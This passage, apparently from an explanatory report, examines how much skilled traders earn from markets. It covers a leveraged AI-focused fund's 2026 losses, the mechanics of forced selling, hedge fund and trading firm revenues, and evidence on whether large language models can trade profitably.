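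The second account seems more likely. To lose $15 billion on an investment that fell by 67%, Jane Street would have needed a stake of about $22 billion, or roughly three quarters of the fund. Sen's sources may also have counted Jane Street's own positions in the same shares. The month was the firm's first losing one in about a decade, though its trading revenue for the year was still above $40 billion.

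The shares Citadel bought rose on the day news of the sale came out, and by late August it had sold about 80% of them at a large profit, according to *Citadel sold 80% of Situational Awareness portfolio gathering huge profits* (Knab, 2026). The rebound suggests that forced selling had pushed prices too low, at least for a few weeks.

In August, the US Securities and Exchange Commission subpoenaed major banks about the fund's trading. Such an inquiry doesn't mean anyone broke the law, as Parmar, Doherty and White (2026) point out in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*.

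Aschenbrenner resumed trading public shares in September. By the end of that month the fund owned more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing for AI. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October, but Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* notes that nobody outside the fund knows whether it still held them. The returns in the table don't include October.

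Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) summarises a November report in the Financial Times that Aschenbrenner was discussing new loans with banks and might raise more money in 2027. But he was more cautious in a letter to investors dated 24 November, according to Dina's *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (2026). He wrote that the fund had stopped borrowing and wasn't taking new money for now, though it might borrow again one day at lower levels.

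### Why falling prices force sales

Suppose a fund has $25 million of its own and borrows $75 million to buy $100 million of shares. Its bank requires the fund's own capital to stay above 20% of the value of the shares.

1. The shares fall by 10%, to $90 million. The fund still owes $75 million, so its capital is $15 million, or 16.7% of the position.
2. To get back to 20%, it sells $15 million of shares and repays part of the loan. It now has $75 million of shares and $60 million of debt.
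3. If its selling pushes the price down by another 4%, the shares are worth $72 million and its capital is $12 million. That is 16.7% again, so it has to sell another $12 million.

The price has fallen by less than 14% and the fund has lost more than half its capital. The real loss would be larger, because this ignores the lower prices the fund gets on the sales themselves. A fund with small positions would escape after the second step, because its sales would barely move the price. A fund whose positions amount to several days of trading volume can't sell quickly without moving the price a lot, and the bank won't wait for it to sell slowly. The $100 billion index position at the start of this section has the same weakness. Building it over 50 days costs little, but a trader who has to close it in two days would pay far more than the square-root law suggests.

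Cliff Asness of AQR told The Free Press, "You never go full Kelly." A fund with four times leverage in shares that can lose half their value in a month is probably betting much more than it should under the Kelly rule.

Shleifer and Vishny modelled this problem in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, with nervous clients in place of banks. Suppose a company is worth $100 million but pessimistic investors would price it at $70 million. Specialist traders who know its true value invest $20 million of their clients' money. In the model, each dollar they invest adds a dollar to the price, so it rises to $90 million. Then the pessimistic investors lower their valuation by another $10 million, to $60 million.

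If the clients leave their money in place, the price settles at about $77 million. The traders have lost money but still own 22% of the company. If the clients withdraw a dollar for every dollar lost, the price falls to $72 million and the traders end up with 17% of the company. They have sold a quarter of their shares just when the expected return has risen from 11% to 39%. Traders who foresee this will invest less to begin with, so the original mispricing is larger too.

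Aschenbrenner's letters seem to illustrate the model. On 24 July, six days before the sale to Citadel, he told investors that falling prices offered some of the best opportunities since early 2025 and invited them to add money, according to Valyu. Too little money arrived in time, and a week later he compared the episode to a bank run. In the model, however, the traders are right about the company's value, and we don't know whether he was right about AI shares. Many of the same shares fell sharply again in October.

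Long-Term Capital Management is the classic case, and it failed the year after Shleifer and Vishny published their paper. Its partners included the Nobel-winning economists Myron Scholes and Robert Merton. The fund bet that the prices of similar bonds would move closer together. Each gap was tiny, so the fund borrowed heavily to increase its profit, and it began 1998 with about $125 billion of assets on less than $5 billion of capital. After Russia defaulted in August, investors rushed to the safest bonds and the gaps widened. According to Valyu, the fund lost $1.85 billion that month, or 44% of its remaining capital.

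By September other firms knew roughly what the fund owned and had good reason to sell before it did. The Federal Reserve arranged for 14 financial institutions to put in $3.625 billion and take over the fund. Like Citadel in 2026, they were able to wait, so they closed its positions gradually and got their money back with a small profit.

### How much money does it take to move the whole market?

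Someone who buys one company's shares is mostly buying from investors who can switch to a similar company. The stock market as a whole has no close substitute, so a very large bet on it may cost more than you would expect from the trading volume. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen, 2021) estimates that moving $1 from bonds into US shares raises the total value of the market by about $5, while standard models imply a few cents. The paper's explanation, the *inelastic markets hypothesis*, is that investors hardly change how many shares they want to own when prices change.

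A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose funds that must hold 80% shares and 20% bonds own the whole stock market. They have $80 billion of shares and $20 billion of bonds. Savers sell $1 billion of other bonds and put the cash into these funds. The funds want to spend $800 million of it on shares, but nobody else has any to sell. They now hold $80 billion of shares and $21 billion of bonds and cash, so they are back at 80% only when the shares are worth $84 billion. The $800 million of attempted buying has added $4 billion to the market's value, or $5 for each $1.

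Real investors are more flexible than this, but many pension funds and mutual funds follow such rules. Hedge funds could trade against the price rise, but they own only a few per cent of the market, and the limits Shleifer and Vishny describe stop them from betting much more.

Gabaix and Koijen's estimate implies that buying $100 billion of shares in a $50 trillion market would raise prices by 1%, which is similar to the 1.75% from the square-root law. If a trader is sure that prices will rise 20%, the most profitable position is one that pushes them up by half that, or 10%. That position would be $1 trillion and would earn around $100 billion. No fund has ever had that much capital or a forecast that reliable, so a lack of money and certainty is usually what limits such bets in practice.

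The trader also has to sell to collect the profit. If the trader's buying raises prices only while the money stays invested, selling reverses the rise, and the part of the paper profit that came from the trader's own market impact disappears. The same may be true of a fund that buys more of the same few shares as it grows, particularly if other investors copy it, as many did with Situational Awareness.

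Economists dispute the $5 estimate. Gabaix and Koijen needed changes in investors' purchases that had nothing to do with news about the economy, so they used unusual purchases by particular groups of large investors. But those groups may have been reacting to news that the statistics don't capture, in which case the news would explain some of the price rise. The estimate is also based on only a few decades of quarterly data.

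Jules van Binsbergen, Benjamin David and Christian Opp (2025) raise a different problem in *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*. How strongly investors respond to a price change depends on how long they expect it to last. If shares become 5% too expensive and investors expect this to fade over 20 years, the yearly return falls by only about a quarter of a percentage point, so they have little reason to sell. If they expect it to fade within a month, they should sell at once. Investors' weak response to one kind of price change therefore doesn't tell us how they would respond to another. If the true figure were $1 instead of $5, the $1 trillion position in our example could be five times as large.

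### Skill or luck?

Critics quoted by Son call Aschenbrenner more lucky than smart. His record is hard to judge because it is short and most of it comes from one idea. The fund held dozens of positions, but nearly all of them lost money together in July, so they count as close to a single bet.

Grinold's rule, from the Medallion section, implies that a record of a few large bets is weak evidence of skill. A forecaster who makes one independent bet a year, with a correlation of 0.3 between forecast and outcome, is twenty times as skilled per forecast as Medallion seems to be. But their Sharpe ratio is only 0.3, so they would need about 44 years to reach a t-statistic of 2.

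If enough managers make bets like these, luck alone will produce some spectacular winners, just as it does among worthless trading rules, and each winner will have a convincing explanation. Aschenbrenner published his forecast before the fund began to trade, so he didn't make it up afterwards, and AI has since advanced about as fast as he predicted. That is good evidence that he can forecast AI, but weaker evidence that he can forecast share prices, which also depend on what everyone else already expects. The July crash, for example, didn't require AI progress to slow down.

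Soros has the strongest claim to repeatable skill. His Quantum fund returned around 30% a year for roughly three decades, despite losing about $2 billion in Russia in 1998. Paulson's later bets went much worse. One of his largest funds lost about half its value in 2011, clients withdrew most of their money over the following years, and he stopped managing outside money in 2020.

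## How much do skilled traders take out of markets altogether?

Medallion made $7.6 billion in 2018, and Paulson's firm made about $15 billion in 2007. We can't simply add up all such profits, because no official statistic separates the profits from better prediction from ordinary investment returns or pay for other services. We can instead estimate the total from the winners' reported profits and check it against other traders' losses.

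### What hedge funds made

LCH Investments, an adviser that chose hedge funds for its clients, estimates each year how much hedge fund managers have made for investors. The total for 2025 was $543 billion, the highest ever, according to the LCH statement in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Top 20 Hedge Funds Earn $115B In 2025*. The 20 managers with the largest lifetime gains made $115.8 billion of that. Both figures are after fees and typically include the managers' gains on their own money.

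Institutional Investor lists the biggest winners in 2025 as TCI, with a record $18.9 billion, Bridgewater, with $15.6 billion, and D.E. Shaw, with $12.7 billion. The top 20 made $115.8 billion, or 21% of the $543 billion that all hedge funds gained that year. The article repeats LCH's statement that they made 41% of the year's gains, but 41% is their share of all gains since the funds began.

Much of the $543 billion isn't alpha, and LCH attributes the gains partly to strong share and bond markets. The top 20 earned 15.7% on 16.6% of the industry's assets, which implies that hedge funds managed about $4.4 trillion and earned about 12% on it. US shares returned about 18% that year and Treasury bills about 4%, so someone with 60% of their money in shares and the rest in bills would also have made about 12%, without forecasting anything. Many hedge funds take less market risk than that, so they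 probably earned some alpha, but it is hard to say how much, and each percentage point of return is worth $44 billion.

The figures also leave out managers' fees, a large part of what skilled traders earn. If funds charged 1.5% of assets and 15% of profits, their fees came to about $160 billion. In Berk and Green's model, clients earn no alpha after fees, so the funds' total alpha before fees would also be $160 billion, or less if clients overpay.

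According to LCH, most of the top 20 funds restricted new investment in 2025 or gave money back. This is consistent with the idea that their strategies can profitably invest only a limited amount of money. Citadel has returned more than $32 billion to its investors since 2017.

### What trading firms made

Another group of winners is non-bank firms that trade mostly with their own money, making markets and taking positions, usually with automated systems. Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge as Jane Street and Citadel Securities drive record* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Crisil Coalition Greenwich that they took in $114 billion in 2025, 45% more than the year before. Banks earned $260.7 billion from trading, but much of that comes from arranging complicated deals for clients.

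Jane Street took in $39.6 billion, more than a third of the trading firms' total. Sen reports that this was more than JPMorgan Chase earned from trading, although Jane Street has only 3,500 employees. Hudson River Trading took in about $12.3 billion, and Citadel Securities, a market maker separate from the Citadel hedge fund, took in about $12.2 billion.

All three firms have done even better in 2026. Jane Street took in $16.1 billion in the first three months. Hudson River took in $11.4 billion from April to June, according to Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*. Citadel Securities took in $7.3 billion in the same quarter, more than three times its revenue a year earlier, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*.

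*城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026), an article in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報), reports that Citadel Securities took in more than $3.4 billion from July to September. That was 29% more than a year earlier but less than half of the previous quarter's total. The firm took in over $15 billion in the first nine months of the year, already more than in any previous full year.

Jane Street had taken in more than $40 billion by mid-August, despite losing about $15 billion in July. If the $40 billion already includes that loss, the firm must have made around $39 billion from April to June and in early August combined. Some of this was probably paper gains that it then lost in July.

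These figures are revenue, meaning trading gains before staff pay and other running costs. The table takes Jane Street's 2025 profit from AllMind's *Jane Street Group posts record $39.6 billion trading revenue* and Citadel Securities' from Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026). Both profits are before interest, tax and depreciation, which makes them look better than the quarterly profits.

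| Firm | Period | Revenue | Profit | Profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | 2025 | $39.6 billion | $31.2 billion | 79% |
| Jane Street | January–March 2026 | $16.1 billion | $10.3 billion | 64% |
| Hudson River | April–June 2026 | $11.4 billion | $7.4 billion | 65% |
| Citadel Securities | 2025 | $12.2 billion | $6.5 billion | 53% |
| Citadel Securities | April–June 2026 | $7.3 billion | $3.3 billion | 45% |

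The reward for skill is somewhere between the revenue and profit columns. Revenue also has to cover computers, data and offices, while profit leaves out the part of the reward that traders and researchers receive as pay.

### How much of this is prediction?

Suppose a market maker buys a share from one customer at $99.99 and sells it to another at $100.01 a minute later. The 2 cents are its payment for being ready to trade, and it could earn them without predicting the price. But it loses money if it sells to someone who knows the share is about to rise, so even a pure market maker has to predict a little.

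Customers who probably have no special information are the easiest to serve, and market makers pay brokers for their orders. Global Trading's *Citadel Securities, IMC paid US$420m for retail flows as options surged* reports that market makers paid an average of 13.4 cents per hundred shares in the third quarter of 2025. Citadel Securities spent $123.1 million on share orders that quarter, and its rival Virtu spent $88.7 million. The firms presumably expect to earn more than that from these customers.

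Crisil Coalition Greenwich attributes $30.2 billion of the trading firms' 2025 revenue to market making and $84.3 billion to trading and investing their own capital. The second figure is closer to what we want to measure, but it includes some gains that have little to do with trading. Jane Street owns stakes in private companies, including Anthropic, and counts increases in their value as revenue. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) reports that such stakes lifted the firm's profits in 2025, when it made $15.5 billion in the last quarter. Sen reports that the firm's AI holdings also helped in early 2026.

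Jane Street's early purchase of part of Anthropic reflected a very good forecast, but the firm can't repeat that trade every day and might not be able to sell the whole stake at the price in its accounts. It hasn't published how much of its revenue comes from these holdings. Sen also describes computer-driven strategies that hold positions for minutes to days, and a part of the firm that works like a hedge fund and holds positions for weeks or months. The profits from both come more clearly from prediction.

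### The value of being first

Some trading profits depend on speed and require almost no forecasting. When the price of a share-index future jumps, offers to sell the shares in that index may stay at their old prices for a few millionths of a second. The first trader to accept those offers makes a nearly certain profit at the expense of the sellers who were too slow to cancel them.

Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (2022). They used the messages that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015. Ordinary exchange data show only the trades that happened, but these messages include failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they also show who lost each race.

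A typical large British company's shares had about one race a minute. The most common length of a race was 5 to 10 millionths of a second, although more than half took longer. The average prize was worth about half a tick. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The races cost investors about $5 for every $100,000 of shares traded, or about **$5 billion a year** on roughly $100 trillion of share trading worldwide.

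This estimate extrapolates from a few weeks of trading in one city to the whole world, and it leaves out futures, currencies, bonds and options. Even if the true figure is several times higher, it is small compared with the trading firms' $114 billion. A new trader who was faster than everyone else but no better at predicting could win most of these races and still earn less from them than Medallion makes.

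### What the losers lose

The best evidence on losses comes from a study of every trade on Taiwan's stock market from 1995 to 1999. *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009) found that trading reduced individual investors' returns by 3.8 percentage points a year. Their losses equalled 2.2% of Taiwan's economic output, or 2.8% of people's total income. Trading raised institutions' returns by 1.5 percentage points a year, and foreign institutions made nearly half of the institutional profits.

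*Individuals Lose Playing the Market*, a UC Davis press release about the research, gives the loss as $32 billion. That must be the five-year total, since 2.2% of Taiwan's output, then about $290 billion a year, is $6.4 billion a year.

Better traders received only about a third of the money individuals lost, or about 0.75% of output. The rest went to commissions and transaction taxes. Individuals lost money to better traders by buying and selling the wrong shares or trading at the wrong time. Almost all of these trading losses came from *aggressive orders*, which accept somebody else's offer immediately. Someone who places an aggressive order pays the market maker's spread and risks accepting an offer from a trader who knows more.

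If people worldwide lost money at that rate, better traders would collect nearly $900 billion a year. That figure is almost certainly too high, because individuals did about nine tenths of the trading in Taiwan, far more than in most large markets. But the losses in Taiwan show that people can lose a great deal to other traders for years without giving up.

French (2008), in *Presidential Address*, estimated that US investors spent an average of 0.67% of the market's value a year trying to beat the market from 1980 to 2006. As CXO Advisory explains, he added up what they paid for mutual funds, institutional managers, hedge funds and trading, then subtracted what they would have paid if everyone had invested passively. CBS News' *The Costs of Active Management* puts the difference at about $80 billion a year.

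At the same rate, investors in a US market worth $60 trillion would pay $400 billion a year. Today's rate is probably lower, because fees have fallen and index funds have grown.

Only some of the money in French's figure reaches skilled traders, as hedge fund fees and market makers' spreads. A lot of it pays for marketing, offices and managers with no skill. The figure also leaves out what investors win from each other, which by Sharpe's arithmetic cancels out for investors as a group.

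French's figure is more useful as a measure of what it costs to keep prices accurate. He estimates that if investors keep paying 0.67% a year, the present value of their future costs is at least 10% of the total value of US shares. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the gains from better information would roughly cover that spending, but in practice clients may be paying too much.

### A rough total

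The next table combines the winners' figures for 2025. It counts gains from prediction before deducting staff pay and other running costs. The percentages in brackets are assumptions.

| Source of profit | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge funds: alpha before fees on $4.4 trillion | $44 billion (1%) | $160 billion (3.6%) | $220 billion (5%) |
| Trading firms: part of the $84.3 billion from their own capital | $21 billion (25%) | $42 billion (50%) | $67 billion (80%) |
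| Trading firms: part of the $30.2 billion from market making | none | $8 billion (25%) | $15 billion (50%) |
| Banks: part of their $260.7 billion of trading revenue | none | $13 billion (5%) | $39 billion (15%) |
| Mutual funds and other investors | none | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| **Total** | **$65 billion** | **$233 billion** | **$391 billion** |
| As a share of world output | 0.06% | 0.20% | 0.33% |
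| As a share of four technology companies' capital spending | 9% | 31% | 53% |

The middle estimate for hedge funds is the fee total above, which assumes that clients break even compared with a passive investment. The low estimate assumes that clients overpay badly, and the high estimate assumes that they beat a passive investment even after fees. For mutual funds, the middle estimate comes from Berk and van Binsbergen's finding that the average US fund added about $1.6 million a year by choosing shares and timing the market. That is about $3 million in today's prices, or roughly $10 billion a year for 3,000 funds.

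The other percentages are little more than guesses. Banks could easily make more from prediction than the table's estimate, and nobody outside Jane Street knows how much of the trading firms' $84.3 billion came from that firm's private stakes. Hedge fund alpha has the largest effect on the total. Cutting it from 3.6% to 1% halves the middle total.

The world probably has enough losing traders to supply the profits in these estimates. In Taiwan, individuals lost about 0.75% of the country's output to better traders. The middle estimate requires skilled traders to take only 0.2% of world output from everybody else, and even the high estimate is less than half of Taiwan's rate. This comparison doesn't show which estimate is closest.

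World output was about $117 trillion in 2025. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports that the four technology companies, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, plan to spend up to about $740 billion between them in 2026 on data centres and other long-lasting equipment. Under the middle estimate, the combined earnings of all the world's skilled traders, before paying for staff or computers, would cover less than four months of that spending.

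### Is the pool fixed?

The total for 2026 will probably be higher. Jane Street's revenue was $10.6 billion in 2023 and $14.2 billion in the first nine months of 2024 (BNN Bloomberg, *Jane Street Reaps $14.2 Billion in First Nine Months of Trading*, 2024). It reached $39.6 billion in 2025. If trading firms' profits from prediction doubled from their 2025 level, the middle estimate would rise by $50 billion.

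Trading firms have taken some of this business from banks, which took fewer risks when regulators tightened the rules after the 2008 financial crisis. But the banks' trading revenue rose too. Crisil Coalition Greenwich's growth rates imply that the two groups together took in about $310 billion in 2024 and $375 billion in 2025, an increase of 21%. Part of the increase is gains on investments, but it's unlikely that all of it is.

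In theory, skilled traders should make larger profits in volatile markets. In Kyle's model, doubling both the volatility of a share's value and the amount of noise trading quadruples an informed trader's profit. Similarly, under the square-root law, if the correlation between a trader's forecasts and the outcome is fixed, the trader's peak profit is proportional to volatility times trading volume.

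Hudson River took in $2.62 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to Disruption Banking's *How Jane Street's Tech-Driven Market-Making is Reshaping Wall Street*. A year later, with war in Iran and sharp swings in AI shares, it took in more than four times as much. Profits that depend on turbulence can fall when markets calm. Citadel Securities' revenue had already dropped by more than half in the next quarter, and Crisil Coalition Greenwich isn't sure whether the 2025 revenues reflect a lasting change or a peak.

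New products also bring in new money to trade against. Some index options now expire on the day people buy them, so a small payment buys a large bet on the next few hours. *Cboe Q3 revenue jumps 18% as index options trading surges* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports record trading of these options on the exchange operator Cboe in the third quarter of 2026. *US options volumes rise 14% as Nasdaq market share slips in Q3* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that trading in US stock options as a whole rose 14.3%.

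Some of that volume comes from professionals, who use options to protect themselves against losses. But inexperienced traders have clearly been good for market makers. Citadel Securities became famous during the craze for "meme stocks", when amateurs on social media drove up the shares of a few struggling companies. It now handles more than a third of individual investors' share trades in the US.

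India has had perhaps the largest rush of amateurs into options. The market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), calculated that individuals lost about 1.06 trillion rupees, or $12 billion, on futures and options in the year to March 2025. On 3 July 2025, SEBI accused Jane Street of manipulating the Nifty Bank index, which tracks Indian bank shares. It temporarily barred the firm from the market and ordered it to hand over 48.4 billion rupees of allegedly unlawful gains, or $503 million according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026).

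SEBI says Jane Street traded bank shares to move the index on days when index options were about to expire. Market impact is normally a cost, but a trader with a much larger position in options on the same shares can lose a little on the shares and make far more on the options. If SEBI is right, these gains came from causing a price move instead of predicting one, so they don't belong in the table above.

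Jane Street denies manipulation. It calls the trades ordinary *index arbitrage*, which means profiting from gaps between the price of an index and the prices of the shares in it. Its lawyers told the appeals tribunal that the shares had sometimes moved in the opposite direction to its trades. The firm also argued that surveillance by India's National Stock Exchange had found nothing wrong (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). SEBI answers that the firm still hasn't clearly explained its strategy (Business Standard, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, 2026). The case was still open in October 2026.

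SEBI lifted the ban after two weeks, once Jane Street had deposited the money, but by October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading in India. Despite losing this market, it had a record year in 2025. Other firms can still trade in India, so the order may have left much of the profit to rivals.

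## Do AI systems trade better than people, and does the advantage last?

Firms such as Renaissance and Jane Street already trade mostly by computer, using trading programs their staff built. Since 2023, researchers and startups have also tested large language models as traders. These are general-purpose AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that learn from large amounts of text, and almost anyone can pay to use one. In public tests so far, most of these models have lost money or done no better than simple trading rules.

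### Contests with real money

The startup Nof1 runs the best-known tests, called Alpha Arena. On 18 October 2025 it gave six AI models $10,000 each and let them trade cryptocurrency futures for 17 days without human help. All six received the same instructions and price data but no news, and could use leverage of up to 20 times. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Max gained 22% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 31%, Grok 4 lost 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 57% and GPT-5 lost 63%.

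Nof1 blamed trading costs for much of the money lost early on, according to Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*. Gemini made 238 trades and Qwen made 43. Claude made only 38 and still lost almost a third of its money, so overtrading can't fully explain the losses.

A second contest began on 20 November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. Eight models traded tokens that track the prices of US technology shares. Each model had $10,000 to trade under each of four sets of rules. Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, according to a 2026 Bloomberg report in ThinkAdvisor. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 35% under rules that let it see its rivals' results. It made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same rules. By late November 2026, Nof1 hadn't started its next season.

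A few weeks of highly leveraged trading can't show much about skill, and with several models in each contest, luck will often produce a winner. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 such contests. Every one had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

Results from larger samples look no better. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two systems, built by their company, in which users set up AI agents to trade for them. One used real money to trade memecoins, cryptocurrencies that began as jokes. The other traded crypto futures, mostly with pretend money at real prices.

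| Test | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first contest | 17 days, 2025 | 2 of 6 models made money; 28% of the total lost |
| Alpha Arena, second contest | 2 weeks, 2025 | 6 of 32 accounts made money; about a third of the total lost |
| Memecoin agents | 21 days, 2026 | 16% of 3,505 accounts made money |
| Crypto futures agents | final week of a 69-day record, 2026 | 15% of active agents made money, against 53% of human amateurs |

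The memecoin agents paid a 2.3% fee on every trade, which would ruin most strategies. But the agents trading futures lost $217,000 over seven weeks and would have lost $148,000 even without fees.

They also ignored risk. Their median leverage was five times in both the calmest and the most volatile markets, although prices moved almost six times as much in the most volatile ones. Under the Kelly rule, a trader with the same Sharpe ratio in both would hold about a sixth as much in the volatile markets. The AI models in the crystal-ball test had a similar weakness, which reading a book about bet sizing largely corrected.

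### Why tests on old data mislead

A backtest can cover years instead of weeks, but a language model's training data includes a lot of text about those years. When someone asks the model how it would have traded in March 2020, its answer can draw on later accounts of the pandemic crash and the recovery.

To measure how much a model had memorized, Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over various 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. In a backtest, this recall would look like forecasting skill, at about 46 times the skill per forecast that Medallion's reported hit rate implies. For periods after the model's training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could be chance.

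Researchers can keep a model from relying on memory by testing it only on dates after its training data ends, but this leaves little data. They can also hide company names, though a model may still recognise a famous event. Live contests rule out memory altogether, but nobody can rerun them, as *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) points out, and the same model may trade very differently the next time.

Backtests can also use future information because of simple timing errors. Many match news to prices by date, so they can trade on a 4.05 p.m. headline at that day's 4 p.m. closing price. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. The rule made 0.32% per trade with this mistake, but lost 0.07% when Wang used the time of publication and traded at the next opening price.

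Wang then ran 91 backtests that avoid this mistake, using six models on 56 large US companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year. Picking a random share from the same industry on the same day would have worked about as well as the models' choices. In 2020 the models' portfolios were 69% in shares at the market's peak and 14% at its lowest point, so they missed much of the recovery.

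A single run would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to be distinguishable from luck, so this test could easily miss a small edge in one model. The average across all the runs is better evidence, and its margin of error barely includes zero. The models Wang tested were also small or mid-sized, and their makers sell stronger ones.

It is unclear how much a stronger model would help. Barton and colleagues gave leading models 416 real trading situations and found no significant difference in the quality of their decisions. In the crystal-ball test, the versions that reasoned longer predicted better. But *The Price of Thought* (2026) cites a study by Sodha in which reasoning models had no advantage in ranking shares once trading costs were included.

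Earnings announcements have known dates and give AI systems a lot to read, but predicting the price is harder than predicting earnings estimates. ThinkAdvisor reports that, in a test by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) tested AI agents that traded around earnings announcements, and none beat all the simple strategies used for comparison. The agents mostly bought before announcements. Doing so before every announcement made an average of 0.18% per trade after costs, nearly all of it in 2020.

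### What a successful firm would publish

The people who run public contests are mostly individuals and startups with a product to promote. A hedge fund with a working AI system would gain little by entering one and would risk showing rivals what to copy.

Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, writes in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, on the blog magis, that the public bots' results are "indistinguishable from random". But he likens these bots to an amateur's app and professional trading systems to a large company's software. Funds have spent years working out how to combine signals and trade cheaply, and they haven't published many of their methods, so a model can't have learned those methods from published text.

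Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told Bloomberg that the same agents should perform better inside a top hedge fund, where they would have private research and cheaper trading. Public tests therefore probably understate what language models can do. We can't tell by how much, because a fund would stay quiet whether or not it had a working system. The trading firms' record revenues in 2026 don't show this either, since volatile markets could have produced them without language models.

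### Reading headlines with ChatGPT

The best-known evidence that a language model can predict share prices comes from *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023, updated several times since). Lopez-Lira and Tang gave GPT-4 news headlines about 4,123 US companies and asked whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024, after GPT-4's training data ended.

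GPT-4 was very good at predicting how the market would react to news. Buying shares when it classified their overnight news as good, and betting against them when it classified the news as bad, would have made money on 93% of days. But prices had already moved by the time the market opened, so only someone who saw the headlines early, like the traders who used stolen press releases, could have earned this return.

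Prices then tended to drift a little further in the same direction. A trader who bought or sold at the opening price and closed the position at the end of the day made an average of 0.34% a day before costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.97. The Sharpe ratio for GPT-3.5 was 1.66, and much older models had negative ones, so better language skills led to better forecasts.

A trading cost of 0.2% to buy a share and sell it again eliminated the profit. Most of the drift was also in small companies' shares, which are hard to trade in large amounts. A good score rather than a neutral one predicted an extra return of 0.49% that day for small companies and about 0.09% for the rest.

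The square-root law gives a rough idea of what these edges are worth in dollars, with Y set to 1:

- A small company's shares trade $5 million a day and move 4% a day. The 0.49% edge has a capacity of about $33,000 and earns $54.
- A large company's shares trade $1 billion a day and move 2% a day. The 0.09% edge has a capacity of about $840,000 and earns roughly $240.

The strategy's Sharpe ratio is near 3, high enough to make a fund famous, but it would make very little money. Lopez-Lira and Tang's sample has about 49,000 overnight headlines a year. Even if every headline were about a company as heavily traded as the large company, which is a far too generous assumption, the strategy would make about $12 million a year.

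### Did ChatGPT's users compete the profit away?

The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell steadily:

| Period | Sharpe ratio before costs |
|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang think the spread of language models may explain this, though they call the evidence suggestive. In their theory, a model earns money when it interprets a headline better than the traders who set the price. As more traders use such models, their orders move the price sooner, and less drift remains.

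The dates only partly fit, because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and its users can't have caused the fall from 6.54 to 3.68. Professional funds already had other language software that might have contributed, but the 6.54 comes from a single quarter, the last of 2021, and has a standard error of about 2. Combining the periods gives a Sharpe ratio of roughly 4.3 before 2023 and 2.0 afterwards. The drop is slightly less than two standard errors, which is reasonable evidence of a decline but weak evidence about its cause.

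Newer tests suggest that the decline has continued, at least for large companies. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi and Parvini (2026) trained a model on 2024 and 2025 news about S&P 500 companies. Its forecasts had a correlation of about 0.06 with later returns in two trial quarters, but only 0.02 in a final test on January to July 2026. None of the trading strategies they had fixed in advance made a convincing profit after costs. Commercial models' readings of the news matched overnight price moves but not moves after the market opened.

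Even 0.02 would be slightly higher than Medallion's implied skill per forecast, but the result has a t-statistic of only 1.7, so it may be luck. Medallion can profit from such a small advantage because its trading costs are so low.

In Wang's backtests, two models did about as well with no headlines, or with headlines about the wrong company, as with the real ones. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It compares six methods across 3,452 companies, and the language model LLaMA-3 predicted returns best, using only news from after its training. This is consistent with the tests on large companies, because the drift was always stronger in small ones.

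Lopez-Lira himself thinks the basic strategy has probably stopped working but might do better in less efficient markets, according to i3 Invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*.

### AI traders that learn only from prices

*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model of a market in which many AI systems trade against people. Each human trader has some private information about an asset's value *v*, while the AI traders see only its price *p*. The AI traders learn by trial and error, keeping a running score for each trading rule and mostly using the rules that have earned the most. Noise traders place random orders.

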